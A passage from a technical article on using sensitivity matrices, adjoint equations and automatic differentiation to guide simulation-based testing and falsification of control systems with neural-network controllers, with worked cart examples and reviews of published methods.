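backwards from the final time T to zero, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The minus sign makes the product λᵀδx constant along the run, where δx is the gap between two neighbouring runs: the change in δx contributes λᵀAδx and the change in λ contributes −λᵀAδx. At time T the product is the change in the final number. It has the same value at time zero, so λ(0) is the gradient with respect to the initial state.

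A brief disturbance at time t adds to the gap in proportion to B, so the gradient with respect to that disturbance is Bᵀλ(t). Solving for λ once gives this gradient for every moment of the run. If the number also depends on states during the run, the backward calculation adds the number's gradient with respect to each of those states to λ when it reaches that state.

For the cart's final position, λ(3) = (1, 0). Near the origin, the effect of a push τ seconds before the end is proportional to τe^(−τ), which is greatest at τ = 1. For the saturated cart, the effect is proportional to τ. Adding up these effects over each second gives the values in the table above.

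### Four ways to obtain the derivatives

**Coupled equations.** The solver can compute S alongside the state. Dang and colleagues describe this as solving n + 1 systems of n equations, one for the state and one for each column of S. That means six equations for the cart and 10,100 for a system with 100 state variables. This takes less computation than n + 1 separate simulations because all the columns use the same Jacobian. The solver can also keep the error in S within a chosen tolerance.

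Computing sensitivities during the simulation takes far more computation for stiff systems, in which some variables change much faster than others. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) estimates on the order of n³m³ operations for a stiff system with m inputs, unless the solver can exploit the structure of the equations.

**Finite differences.** A tester with black-box access can change one starting value or input by a small amount ε, run the simulation again and divide the change in the result by ε. This takes one extra run for each value, or two for better accuracy. Choosing ε is difficult because the system's curvature distorts the result if ε is too large, and numerical error distorts it if ε is too small. Sapienza and colleagues illustrate this with a simple oscillator. When they calculated its motion from the exact formula,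 the best ε was about 10⁻⁶. The errors were larger when they used a numerical solver.

Suppose the cart's simulated position has an error of about 10⁻⁶. If the tester moves a start at the origin by 10⁻⁶, the final position should change by only 2 × 10⁻⁷, which the error could hide. Moving the start by 10⁻³ avoids this. In a simulator that isn't deterministic, random variation between runs has the same effect as numerical error, and ε has to be even larger.

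**Automatic differentiation** applies the chain rule to every arithmetic operation in the simulator's code. In forward mode, the program stores a derivative with each number and updates both together. When it computes tanh(y), for instance, it also multiplies the derivative of y by 1 − tanh²(y). Reverse mode records the operations and works back through them from the output, as in neural network training.

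In *A Comparison of Automatic Differentiation and Continuous Sensitivity Analysis* (2018), Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues timed these methods on four models. Forward automatic differentiation computed the sensitivities fastest on all four. For a predator-prey model with two equations, it took 120 microseconds, while the coupled equations took at least 180 and finite differences took 670. For a stiff chemical model with 50 equations and 100 parameters, it took 0.65 seconds, while the coupled equations took at least 140 seconds and finite differences took 3.9. The coupled equations were so slow partly because the software stored the whole Jacobian even though most of its entries were zero, so the ranking depends on the software as well as the method.

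Automatic differentiation can also give a wrong answer without warning. Many solvers lengthen their time steps when the estimated error is small. Sapienza and colleagues built a system whose state stays constant, so the solver detected no error and took longer and longer steps, even though the derivatives were changing. The computed derivative was 6,278, but the correct value was 213.

A cart at rest at the origin has the same problem, because its state never changes. If the solver covered all three seconds in one step of Euler's method, the simplest method, it would compute S = I + 3A = (1, 3; −3, −5). The largest singular value of this matrix is 6.6, more than 20 times the correct 0.31. The solver can avoid this by including the error in the derivatives when it chooses its step length.

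Solving the adjoint equation backward in time takes about as much computation for ten inputs as for ten thousand, but each additional output needs another backward pass. The backward pass also requires the states from the forward run. Storing them all can take a lot of memory, so some programs save only occasional checkpoints and recompute the states in between.

Solving the state equation backwards from the end would avoid the storage, but Sapienza and colleagues warn that it can be very inaccurate. It is particularly inaccurate for a well-controlled system, because the controller shrinks errors over time and solving backwards makes them grow. For the cart near the origin, they grow by a factor of up to about 440,000 over ten seconds.

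For small systems, the overhead of a backward pass may outweigh the time it saves. When Rackauckas and colleagues computed the gradient of a single number, forward automatic differentiation took 0.23 milliseconds on the predator-prey model, while solving the adjoint equation took at least 6.9 milliseconds. On a smaller version of the chemical model, with 18 equations, the adjoint method was faster, taking 0.48 seconds compared with 0.66. Sapienza and colleagues suggest forward methods when there are fewer than 50 state variables and parameters in total, though they note that this threshold changes as the software improves.

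| Method | Access needed | Extra work | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled equations | Grey-box | n equations per starting value or input | Few inputs, many outputs |
| Finite differences | Black-box | One or two runs per starting value or input | Few inputs, many outputs |
| Forward automatic differentiation | White-box | Grows with the number of inputs | Few inputs, many outputs |
| Adjoint equation | Grey-box | One backward pass per output | Many inputs, few outputs |

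A 30-second disturbance that changes every tenth of a second has 300 values. Finding how each value affects the final position would take at least 300 extra runs with finite differences, but only one backward pass with the adjoint equation.

If the plant is a black box but the network is available, a tester can compute ∂g/∂x exactly from the network and estimate ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂u by finite differences, provided the simulator can start from any chosen state. A tester can also learn the derivatives from recorded runs. *NeuralExplorer* (2020), for example, uses neural networks to approximate sensitivity.

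### Networks with memory, kinks and clocks

A recurrent network keeps internal memory variables z, which become part of the state. If z' = r(x, z) and u = g(x, z), the closed-loop Jacobian is

A = ( ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂x), (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂z) ; ∂r/∂x, ∂r/∂z )

With 64 memory variables, the cart's sensitivity matrix would grow from 4 entries to 4,356. But if the memory always starts at zero, the tester needs only the two columns for starting position and velocity, which together have 132 entries.

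Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Their output has a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1 and is undefined. Yaghoubi and Fainekos exclude such networks because their method requires smooth neurons. The kinks are less of a problem for the sensitivity equation alone. In *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023), a switch needs no correction if the state does not jump and its rate of change is the same on both sides. A ReLU network meets both conditions because its output is continuous. The solver can continue with the new value of A if the trajectory crosses the kink cleanly and doesn't run along it.

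If a network instead chooses between separate commands, such as "brake" and "continue", its output jumps when the choice changes. The rate of change then jumps too, so S needs a correction.

Most controllers run on a computer that reads the sensors at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next reading. The tester should then compute a Jacobian for each interval. If Φ gives the state at the end of the interval from the state x and command u at its beginning, this Jacobian is

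∂Φ/∂x + (∂Φ/∂u)(∂g/∂x)

The interval between sensor readings can greatly change the sensitivity. Near the origin, a cart whose controller reads the sensors once a second has the Jacobian (0.5, 0; −1, −1) for each interval. Over three seconds, the largest singular value is 1.25, four times the 0.31 of the continuous controller. A controller that takes ten readings a second gives 0.28. The network is the same in all three cases, so a tester who used the continuous equation for the slower controller would greatly underestimate how far apart nearby runs end.

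These updates need no further correction because a clock triggers them, and nearby runs therefore update at the same moment.

### Corrections when a trajectory jumps between modes

When the state triggers a switch, nearby runs switch at different times. The plain sensitivity equation omits this effect, as Rackauckas and colleagues show with a small example. A variable x falls from 1 at a rate a, while y rises from 0 at a rate b until x reaches zero, and then stays at b/a. With a = 2 and b = 1, the derivative of the final y with respect to a is −b/a² = −0.25, because a faster fall in x leaves y less time to rise. The plain equation gave 0. It also gave 1 instead of 0.5 for the derivative with respect to b, because it still included the effect of b after y had stopped rising.

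The general correction takes two steps. Suppose the switch happens when c(x) = 0, and let R be the rule that gives the new state from the old one. F⁻ and F⁺ are the rates of change just before and after the switch, ∇c is the gradient of c written as a row, and DR is the Jacobian of R. A run that is δx away from the original reaches the boundary later by

δt = −(∇c δx) / (∇c F⁻)

During that time it still follows the old equation while the original run follows the new one. The gap after both have switched is therefore DR(δx + F⁻δt) − F⁺δt. Substituting for δt shows that the gap is Ξδx, where

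Ξ = DR + (F⁺ − DR F⁻) ∇c / (∇c F⁻)

Ξ is the saltation matrix, or jump matrix. The tester multiplies S by Ξ at the switch and then continues with the sensitivity equation for the new mode. In the example, Ξ = (1, 0; 0.5, 1). Just before the switch, the derivatives of x and y with respect to a are −0.5 and 0. Multiplying by Ξ changes the derivative of y to −0.25, the correct value.

The correction matters even more when the state itself jumps. Suppose the cart hits a wall at p = −1 and rebounds at half its speed. The rebound changes only the velocity, so DR alone leaves a position gap of 0.01 between two carts unchanged. But by the time the second cart reaches the wall, the first has already rebounded to 0.005 away from it. Ξ contains the correct factor for the gap, −0.5.

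Kong and colleagues describe two situations in which Ξ fails. If the trajectory only grazes the boundary, ∇c F⁻ approaches zero and the correction grows without limit. This happens when a cart barely touches the wall and a slightly different run would miss it. If two switches happen at once, as when both feet of a robot land together, nearby runs may switch in a different order, and a single matrix can't describe all of them.

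Dang and colleagues applied sensitivities to a car with several control modes. This worked because the state did not jump at a switch and because the car kept each mode for a fixed time, so nearby runs changed mode at the same time. Dang and colleagues gave the first reason, but it is not enough in general. In the example with x and y, neither variable jumps, yet the plain equation is wrong.

Finite differences and automatic differentiation can include the timing effect without a separate correction, and automatic differentiation gave the correct −0.25 in the example. But the simulator must locate the moment of the switch accurately. If it checks for a switch only at fixed time steps, a very small change in the initial state usually leaves the switch at the same step, and the derivative then omits the timing effect.

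### What current simulators offer

Several physics simulators now compute derivatives themselves. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes Brax, which runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors and similar hardware; Nimble, which handles jointed bodies and hard contacts; and Warp, NVIDIA's Python framework for writing differentiable simulations. *CLASH* (2026) describes MJX, a differentiable version of the widely used robotics simulator MuJoCo, but cautions that such tools can lose speed, numerical stability or realism in complicated contacts. *Ostrich* (2026) refers to a release candidate for version 1.2 of Newton, a newer NVIDIA simulator.

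A tester who has written the system as differential equations can use a solver with built-in sensitivities. Sapienza and colleagues list several, including CVODES in C, SciMLSensitivity in Julia and Diffrax in Python. CVODES estimates the Jacobian terms by finite differences unless the user supplies them, so a tester who has the network's exact Jacobian should supply it.

Two simulators can return different derivatives for the same physical model. Many simulators find each new state by repeatedly improving a guess, and stop after a limited number of attempts. Shu and colleagues explain that some differentiate the calculation that ran, while others differentiate the equation as if they had solved it exactly. The first kind of derivative predicts nearby simulations better, because those runs also stop early.

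A tester can try a tool on the example with x and y before relying on it for a system that switches modes. If the tool returns 0 instead of −0.25, it does not account for the timing of switches.

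## Using sensitivity to discard simulations and to place new ones

Derivatives from finished runs can help a tester decide which inputs to vary, which runs to skip and where to add more.

### Ranking inputs by their effect

A tester can't rank inputs by their derivatives alone, because some inputs can vary much more than others. Each derivative should first be multiplied by the largest change the tester allows in that input. Suppose the cart starts near p = 20 and its position sensor has a constant error e, so that u = −tanh(p + e + 2v). The effects on the cart's position after three seconds are:

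| Input | Derivative | Largest change | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting velocity | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Constant disturbance | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Sensor error | about 0 | 0.5 | about 0 |

The derivative for the starting velocity is three times that for the starting position, but the velocity has less than a third of the effect. Fixing the starting velocity at zero would change the final position by at most 0.3, while all the inputs together can change it by 3.55. The sensor error looks even safer to fix, because a saturated neuron gives the same command whatever the error is.

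After 30 seconds the ranking is very different. The cart has come to rest where p + e = 0, so the derivative with respect to e is −1, and the starting position and velocity no longer matter. A tester who had fixed e at zero would never see the cart stop half a unit from the origin. Ranking inputs by their largest effect at any time in the run is therefore better.

With ten levels per input, fixing four of ten inputs cuts a grid from 10¹⁰ runs to 10⁶. Fixing inputs also helps searches that measure distances between test cases, because irrelevant inputs distort those distances. It doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for plain random sampling, because fixing an input that has no effect on a failure leaves the probability of failure per run unchanged.

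### Screening over the whole range

A derivative describes the system at one point, and an input with no effect there may have a large effect elsewhere. Take the function

y = x₁ + 4x₂²

where both inputs range from −1 to 1. At the origin, the derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂. A local ranking would discard x₂. Yet x₂ can change y by 4 and x₁ can change it by only 2.

Global methods avoid this by sampling the whole range. *Improving Model Validity with Sensitivity Analysis* (Zimmermann, Futász and Cederbladh, 2026) recommends starting with the Morris method, which takes fairly little computation, and then applying the Sobol method, which takes more, to the inputs that turn out to matter.

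The Morris method starts from a random point on a grid and changes one input at a time by a fixed step Δ. The elementary effect of an input is the resulting change in y divided by Δ. With k inputs, one pass takes k + 1 runs, and the tester repeats it from several starting points. In the example, with four grid levels per input and a step of 4/3, the elementary effect of x₁ is always 1, while the effect of x₂ is −2.67 or 2.67, depending on the starting point. These two values average to zero, so the method ranks inputs by the mean of the absolute values, which is 2.67 for x₂. It also reports the standard deviation of the elementary effects. A large value means that the effect of the input depends on where the tester measures it.

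The Sobol method divides up the variance of y. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester knew that input. Its total-order index is the share that would remain, on average, if the tester knew every other input. Here each input's two indices are equal, at 19% for x₁ and 81% for x₂. They differ when inputs interact. For y = x₁x₂, both first-order indices are 0 and both total-order indices are 100%, because neither input has any average effect without the other. A tester should therefore discard an input only if its total-order index is small.

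For ten inputs, ten Morris passes take 110 runs. A common scheme for estimating both Sobol indices takes N(k + 2) runs, or 12,000 if N is 1,000. A local ranking needs one run and a backward pass. A tester who can compute derivatives with little computation can also average their absolute values over many random runs. In the first example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which ranks them correctly.

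Zimmermann and colleagues describe a Python library that runs both global methods on models in a standard exchange format, which more than 250 modelling tools can export. The user has to set the range of each input, and the results depend on those ranges.

Testers also screen inputs with designed experiments. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues examine whether an autonomous vessel can detect a ship in distress. They vary twelve inputs, including wind speed, visibility and camera resolution, between a low and a high value, which gives 4,096 combinations. They use an orthogonal array, a small set of combinations in which every pair of inputs takes each pair of values equally often. For twelve two-valued inputs, 16 runs can be enough. They then use regression to estimate the average effect of each input.

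But the screening that saves these simulations can also discard inputs that matter. The first example function has the same value at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1, so a design with only those two levels would discard x₂. Haugen and colleagues plan a second pass with fewer inputs and more levels, but it won't include any input dropped in the first. They also set interactions aside during screening, though they acknowledge that interactions may cause the bad behaviour they are looking for. For instance, poor visibility might matter only when the other ship is far away.

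No screening method rules out a small region where a discarded input matters. Letting the discarded inputs vary at random in some of the later runs is a precaution that takes little extra effort.

### Letting one run stand for its neighbours

The sensitivity matrix maps a small ball of initial states to an ellipsoid around the final state. The tester can then use one run to represent every run that starts in the ball. Dang and colleagues extend this to disturbances that vary in steps. They take a neighbourhood of the initial state and a neighbourhood of each step's disturbance, multiply each by its sensitivity, and add the results.

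To check whether the resulting set touches a forbidden region, they enclose it in a box. Dang and colleagues find each face of the box by solving a linear program. If the initial state and the disturbances also vary within boxes, though, there is a simple formula. Let r_j be the largest change in initial variable j, and ρ_k the largest change in the disturbance during step k. The largest change in final variable i is then

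Σ_j |∂x_i/∂x_j(0)| r_j + Σ_k |∂x_i/∂w_k| ρ_k

Suppose the cart starts within 0.1 of p = 20, with a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1, and the disturbance in each of three one-second steps is between −0.05 and 0.05. The starting state can change the final position by up to 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the disturbance can change it by up to (2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) × 0.05 = 0.225. Every run in this neighbourhood therefore ends within 0.625 of 15.5. If the cart must be to the right of p = 14 after the three steps, one simulation is enough to justify skipping all the others.

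The prediction is accurate here because the saturated cart behaves almost exactly like a linear system. In general, the estimate leaves out the higher-order terms of the Taylor series, so the true set can extend beyond the estimated one. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the neighbourhood's size. For example, the tanh in the cart's neuron has a slope of 0.42 at an input of 1. Extrapolating along this slope gives an error of 0.012 when the input changes by 0.2, and 0.003 when it changes by 0.1.

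Smaller neighbourhoods are more accurate, but covering the same set takes more of them. For a system with six state variables, halving their width in every direction means 64 times as many neighbourhoods. Covering the possible disturbances takes even more simulations. If the tester splits the range of the disturbance in two at each of N steps, there are 2^N combinations to simulate, which is more than a billion for 30 steps. Dang and colleagues therefore compute neighbourhoods only around runs that come close to violating the requirement.

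### A tree that explores and checks for danger

Their algorithm grows a tree of states from the initial state. The tester first chooses a time step, a finite list of disturbance values with a neighbourhood around each, and a bad set of states that the system must not enter. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a part of the state space that the tree has covered poorly, as measured by star discrepancy, and draws a random goal state there.
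2. It finds the state in the tree nearest to the goal.
3. From that state, it finds the disturbance value that brings the system closest to the goal in one time step, and adds the resulting state to the tree.
4. If the new state is in the bad set, the algorithm stops and reports the system as unsafe.
5. If the new state is only close to the bad set, the algorithm traces the path back to the start and computes the neighbourhood of the whole path. If the neighbourhood overlaps the bad set, it stops and reports the system as "not robustly safe".

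If neither happens within a set number of repetitions, the result is "no violation found".

Reusing states already in the tree saves work because a new branch needs only one more time step instead of a whole new simulation. But the simulator has to be able to start from any saved state, including the memory of a recurrent network. Unreachable goals waste effort here too. Suppose a cart starts at p = 20 and the goal is to be at rest at p = 25. The nearest state is the start, and the best disturbance is 0.5. Each time the algorithm draws this goal, it simulates the same step again.

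A finding of "unsafe" comes with a simulated violation, while "not robustly safe" is an estimate that some nearby run might violate the requirement. That estimate can be wrong because it leaves out higher-order terms or because the box is larger than the set inside it, so the tester should follow it up with a simulation. The formula for the box suggests which simulation to run, since pushing each input to the end of its range in the direction given by the sign of its derivative produces the most extreme predicted run.

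### How well the tree algorithm worked

Dang and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simplified quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors. The model's six state variables are the horizontal position, the height, the tilt and their rates of change. A conventional linear controller flies the quadrotor through three waypoints, using an inexact measurement of the tilt rate. The tilt must stay below 0.15 radians, or about 8.6 degrees. The estimated neighbourhood of one trajectory crossed this limit, so the algorithm declared the system not robustly safe. Dang and colleagues call the result preliminary. The example illustrates the method but gives little evidence of how well it performs, because they report no simulated run that exceeded the limit and do not say how large the measurement error could be.

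The other tests compare the algorithm with the same tree search without sensitivity. For a car model with five state variables, the version with sensitivity reported "not robustly safe" after 7,643 steps, while the plain version found a violation after 20,751. The gain in computing time was smaller (0.56 minutes compared with about one minute) because each neighbourhood takes time to compute. The comparison favours the version with sensitivity because it can stop at a suspected violation, while the plain version has to find a real one.

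On randomly chosen linear systems with 10 to 200 state variables, the version with sensitivity needed between 11% and 73% fewer steps than the plain search in four of five tests. In the fifth, it stopped after about 125 steps and two seconds, while the plain search had found nothing after 50,000 steps and nearly seven minutes. Presumably the tree could come near the bad set in that test but seldom enter it. None of the tests used a neural network, and linear systems are the most favourable case because the sensitivity estimate has no higher-order error.

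Neighbourhoods are also useful after a search has found a violation. Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2017), in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use simulations to analyse the runs around a set of known counterexamples. If most neighbours also violate the requirement, ordinary variation could easily cause the failure. If almost none do, the counterexample may depend on an unlikely coincidence.

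### Predicting outcomes with a neural network

A tester can also train a neural network on finished runs to predict the outcomes of other runs. Lance Sherry's group at George Mason University proposes this for accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. In one of the group's examples, an aircraft taking off from Munich airport deflected the radio signal that guides landings. The automatic landing system of a Boeing 777 followed the deflected signal and landed the plane beside the runway. Once there was weight on the wheels, the automation disabled the button the crew needed to abort the landing.

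The group's model of this accident has 15 components, and simulating every plausible combination of starting conditions would take too long. In *Concept-of-Operations for Testing AI Systems*, Sherry, Shortle and colleagues (2021) propose several ways to reduce the simulation time. Designed experiments would select the combinations to run. Importance sampling would draw dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then correct the estimated probabilities for the oversampling. Simulation splitting would copy a run as it approaches danger and continue each copy differently. The presentation sets out a plan and reports no results.

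A later presentation, Sherry's *Towards the Use of Deep Learning Neural Networks for System Validation Testing*, does report results. It describes training a network on pairs of starting and final conditions and using it as a "look-up table" for combinations nobody has simulated. The tester then simulates only the combinations that the network predicts to be unsafe. The test system was an object that bounces back and forth along ten cells, and the network had to predict the final cell for each of the 20 combinations of starting cell and direction. With one combination held out of training, the networks predicted 16 of the 20 correctly. Duplicating the combinations that were harder to learn in the training data raised this to 19. A ten-by-ten version with 800 combinations gave about the same percentages, 80% and 95%.

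Even 95% accuracy could save many simulations. Suppose 100 of a million combinations are unsafe and the network is right 95% of the time for both safe and unsafe combinations. It would flag about 50,000 combinations, 95 of them unsafe, so the tester would run a twentieth as many simulations but miss five unsafe combinations. In practice the network might miss more, because its errors may not be spread evenly. Sherry describes the combinations that were hard to learn as ones with unusual behaviour, and these are the ones a tester most wants to find. The group also identified these combinations by training on all 20 outcomes, and a tester of a larger system wouldn't have every outcome.

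Neither presentation uses Jacobians, sensitivity matrices or controllability. A sensitivity matrix needs no training data and gives the direction in which the outcome changes fastest, but it is valid only near one run. A trained network can predict across the whole range, including across a bounce, if the training runs represent that range well.

### Adding runs where sensitivity is high

Where sensitivity is low, one run can represent a large neighbourhood. Where it is high, neighbouring runs separate quickly, and the tester needs more of them to see everything the system does. A common measure of this separation is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

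(1/T) ln σ

where T is the length of the run and σ is the largest singular value of S(T). It is the average exponential rate at which the fastest-separating neighbours move apart, and it is negative if all neighbours end up closer together. Over three seconds, the exponent for the cart is −0.39 per second at the origin and 0.40 at p = 20.

A system with two possible outcomes shows why this helps. Suppose x is the sideways position of a vehicle that has to pass an obstacle, and

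x' = x − x³

The vehicle settles at x = 1, on one side of the obstacle, if it starts with x above zero, and at x = −1, on the other side, if it starts with x below zero. After three seconds, the derivative of x with respect to its initial value is 20.1 for a start at 0 and 0.02 for a start at 0.5, which correspond to exponents of 1.0 and −1.3. All starts from 0.5 to 1 end within 0.004 of one another, so a single run can represent them.

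If the tester wants the final positions of neighbouring runs to be no more than 0.1 apart, evenly spaced starts between −1 and 1 must be about 0.005 apart, which takes 400 runs. About 20 runs are enough if the tester spaces the starts according to the sensitivity, with most of them close to zero. The sensitivity calculation doesn't use a stated requirement, so it can also reveal a boundary between two behaviours that nobody thought to specify.

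But the tester has to find the sensitive region first. If the first four starts are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the sensitivity is tiny at all of them, although the boundary lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The outcomes still show that a boundary is there, because extrapolating from the run at 0.5 predicts that a start at zero will end near 0.99, while extrapolating from −0.5 predicts −0.99. A tester can look for points where the predictions from neighbouring runs disagree and simulate those next. As with mode sequences, some runs still need to be random, to catch narrow pockets between runs whose predictions agree.

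High sensitivity doesn't always mean that behaviour changes, either. The exponent at p = 20 is positive only because a cart with a slightly different velocity drifts away while the controller is saturated. All the neighbouring carts do the same, so extra runs there would show nothing new. In a system with both kinds of region, the tester should check whether a few widely spaced runs show different kinds of behaviour before adding many more.

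### Searching on both sides of a failure boundary

Sensitivity can be low at the boundary between passing and failing. If a requirement limits p to 1, runs in which p peaks at 0.99 and 1.01 are on opposite sides of the boundary but may otherwise be almost identical. To find this kind of boundary, the tester has to use the requirement.

Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, search for pairs of nearly identical runs where one passes and the other fails. In their simulations, another car changes lanes close to an autonomous car. In each pair, the other car follows almost the same path at almost the same acceleration, but it hits the autonomous car in only one run. This excludes collisions in which the other driver rams the autonomous car, because the autonomous car could do little about them.

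The search uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random paths, scores them, fits a new probability distribution to the best ones and repeats. A pair scores higher when its two members are similar to each other and different from the pairs already found. The search needs only black-box access and no sensitivity matrices. But each pair gives similar information to a finite difference, since it shows a small change in the input that changes the outcome.

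Litton and colleagues used the runs to train classifiers that predict a collision from data recorded between three seconds and one second beforehand. The best, a random forest, detected 99% of collisions, and 95% of its warnings were correct. When they trained the random forest only on pairs from the boundary, it misclassified one of 520 ordinary lane changes without a collision and detected 95% of the collisions in runs farther from the boundary. Runs close to the boundary were thus nearly enough to predict the outcomes on both sides of it, which is relevant to deciding where to place new runs.

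All of these runs involve the same kind of lane change, and the classifier received exact positions and speeds from the simulator. Litton and colleagues also do not compare the number of simulations they ran with the number another search would have needed, so it is unclear how many simulations a sensitivity matrix could save by indicating which small change to try.

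## Steering simulations towards a chosen state or a violation

A tester can use derivatives to steer simulations towards a particular state or violation. After each run, the tester measures how far the system ended from the target and uses the derivatives to choose a change to the initial state or the disturbance that should bring the next run closer. The main methods differ in how they obtain the derivatives. Yaghoubi and Fainekos take them from linearisations of the model, Goyal and Duggirala's *NeuralExplorer* learns them from finished runs, and a group at MIT differentiates the simulator itself.

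### Turning a requirement into a target

The robustness value is awkward to differentiate because it consists of minima and maxima over many moments and conditions. It has a kink wherever a different moment or condition becomes the worst one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say that many falsification tools use derivative-free search methods because of these kinks and the complexity of the simulated system.

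Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoid differentiating the robustness value. S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool, also returns the critical time t*, when the trajectory comes closest to a violation, and the critical point z*, the nearest violating state at that time. The robustness value of a passing run is the distance between x(t*) and z*. A neighbouring run can't have a robustness value greater than its own distance from z* at time t*, so the search can minimise a smooth function instead:

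J = ½ ‖x(t*) − z*‖²

The method repeats these steps:

1. It simulates the current initial state and disturbance and finds the robustness value, t* and z*. If the robustness value is negative, it stops.
2. It extracts linearisations at sample times along the trajectory and interpolates between them to get A(t) and B(t).
3. It solves the adjoint equation backwards from t*, starting with λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*.
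4. It changes the initial state by −hλ(0) and the disturbance at each moment by −hBᵀλ(t), where h is the step size. If a value would leave its allowed range, the method sets it to the nearest limit.
5. It simulates again. If the robustness value has fallen, it multiplies h by a constant greater than 1 and computes a new direction. If not, it divides h by the same constant and reuses the old direction.

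If the network has memory, its memory variables have no target, so their entries in λ(t*) are zero. The disturbance can take any shape over time, because the adjoint equation gives a derivative for every moment.

Suppose the cart starts at rest at the origin and must be between p = −0.3 and p = 0.5 after three seconds. With no disturbance it stays at 0, the robustness value is 0.3, and the nearest violating position is −0.3. So λ(3) = (0.3, 0), and the method changes the disturbance τ seconds before the end by −0.3hτe^(−τ). With h = 4.3, the strongest push is −0.47, within the limit of 0.5, and the linearised cart would end at −0.302. The real cart ends slightly further left because its neuron pushes back less than in the linearised model, so one step finds a violation. With h = 1, the first step would move the cart only to −0.07, and the method would need more steps.

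### The steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on a simulated steam condenser with five state variables. A recurrent network with six memory variables controls it. The steam flow can vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds after the start.

They compared random sampling and simulated annealing, each with and without gradient steps. Simulated annealing is a random search that usually keeps improvements but sometimes accepts a worse input, which helps it to leave poor regions. In the combined versions, gradient steps began after 50 random samples or 30 annealing samples in a row had failed to lower the robustness value. Each method had 50 trials of up to 60 seconds:

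| Search | Trials with a violation | Average runs | Average time | Average lowest robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 600 | over 60 s | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 600 | over 60 s | 0.0503 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 | 87 | 15.8 s | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 | 62 | 13.1 s | −0.0016 |

The random trials made about 30,000 runs in total without a violation. If those runs were independent, each probably had a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation. The gradient steps took fewer than 40 runs on average, since the samplers used at least 50 or 30 of the runs without finding an improvement.

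Gradients reduce the total time by a smaller proportion than the number of runs. Each run took about 0.1 seconds without gradients and an average of about 0.2 seconds with them, because the computer also had to extract linearisations and solve the adjoint equation. The violations were also very slight, so a tester should repeat such runs with a more accurate solver, especially when the margin is tiny. In the other system that Yaghoubi and Fainekos tried, gradient steps alone found a violation with a robustness value of −7.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is smaller in magnitude than the numerical error of many simulations.

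### Why gradient steps need a sampler

On the condenser, gradient steps alone came close to a violation but did not find one. Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran the search from constant steam flows of 3.99, 4 and 4.01, where the robustness values were 0.241, 0.206 and 0.171. The search lowered all three values to between 0.0002 and 0.0004.

Gradient steps can get stuck, like any other search that only lowers the robustness value. In the cart example, a constant starting disturbance of 0.2 leaves the cart near 0.16, which is closer to the limit at 0.5 than to the one at −0.3, so the method pushes it to the right. Even the strongest allowed push, 0.5 throughout, brings the cart only to 0.445, and the search gets stuck with a robustness value of 0.055. Pushing left would eventually violate the other limit, but small steps in that direction first raise the robustness value.

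The search gets stuck at the same point whenever it starts from a constant disturbance above about 0.125, and such constants make up 37.5% of the allowed range. If the tester runs it from five random constants, the chance that all five runs get stuck is 0.7%. A global sampler provides these starting points, and the gradient steps improve each one much faster than further sampling would.

The condenser runs may also have stalled for the simpler reason that the search steps shrink near a violation. The critical point z* lies on the edge of the violating region, so x(t*) − z*, and the step size with it, shrinks as the run approaches that region. Yaghoubi and Fainekos don't examine this possibility, but it would explain why all three searches stopped so close to zero. If so, aiming at a point slightly inside the violating region might have been enough to produce a violation. Three starts on one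 system are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Learning inverse sensitivity from finished runs

In *NeuralExplorer*, the tester names a target state z and a time t, and the program searches for an initial state from which the system is near z at time t. This requires the inverse sensitivity, the change in the initial state that would move the state at time t by a chosen amount v. For small changes, this is S(t)⁻¹v.

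For the cart at p = 20, S(3)⁻¹ = (1, −3; 0, 1). To make the cart 0.1 faster after three seconds without changing its final position, the tester should raise the starting velocity by 0.1 and lower the starting position by 0.3. Near the origin, the controller removes most of the starting difference within three seconds, so the inverse is very large. To move the final position by 0.1 without changing the final velocity, the linear formula gives a start 4 units to the left with 6 units more velocity, which is too far away for the linear estimate to be valid.

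*NeuralExplorer* trains a neural network to predict inverse sensitivity. Any two finished runs provide training data, because the tester knows the difference between their states at the start and at every later time. The method needs no equations or backward simulations, so it works with a black box. To reach a target state, the program simulates from a random start, measures the remaining difference from the target, uses the network to predict how to change the start, and simulates again.

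Goyal and Duggirala tried this on 14 systems, two of which had neural-network controllers. They report that five rounds usually reduced the run's distance from the target to 10% or less of its initial value. But their detailed results give a range over ten targets for each system, and for 13 of the 14 that range extends above 10%. For the two with neural-network controllers, the ranges were 3% to 12% (a car on a hill) and 2% to 13% (a quadrotor).

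A tester can also use the program without a requirement. Goyal and Duggirala, for example, gave the program targets further and further up the left-hand hill to find how far the car could go.

### How NExG takes smaller steps

Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, improved the method by training the network only on small changes. Two parameters control the search. The scaling factor s is the fraction of the remaining gap that each step tries to close, and the correction period p is the number of steps between simulations. (Here p is a count and not the cart's position.) The loop works as follows:

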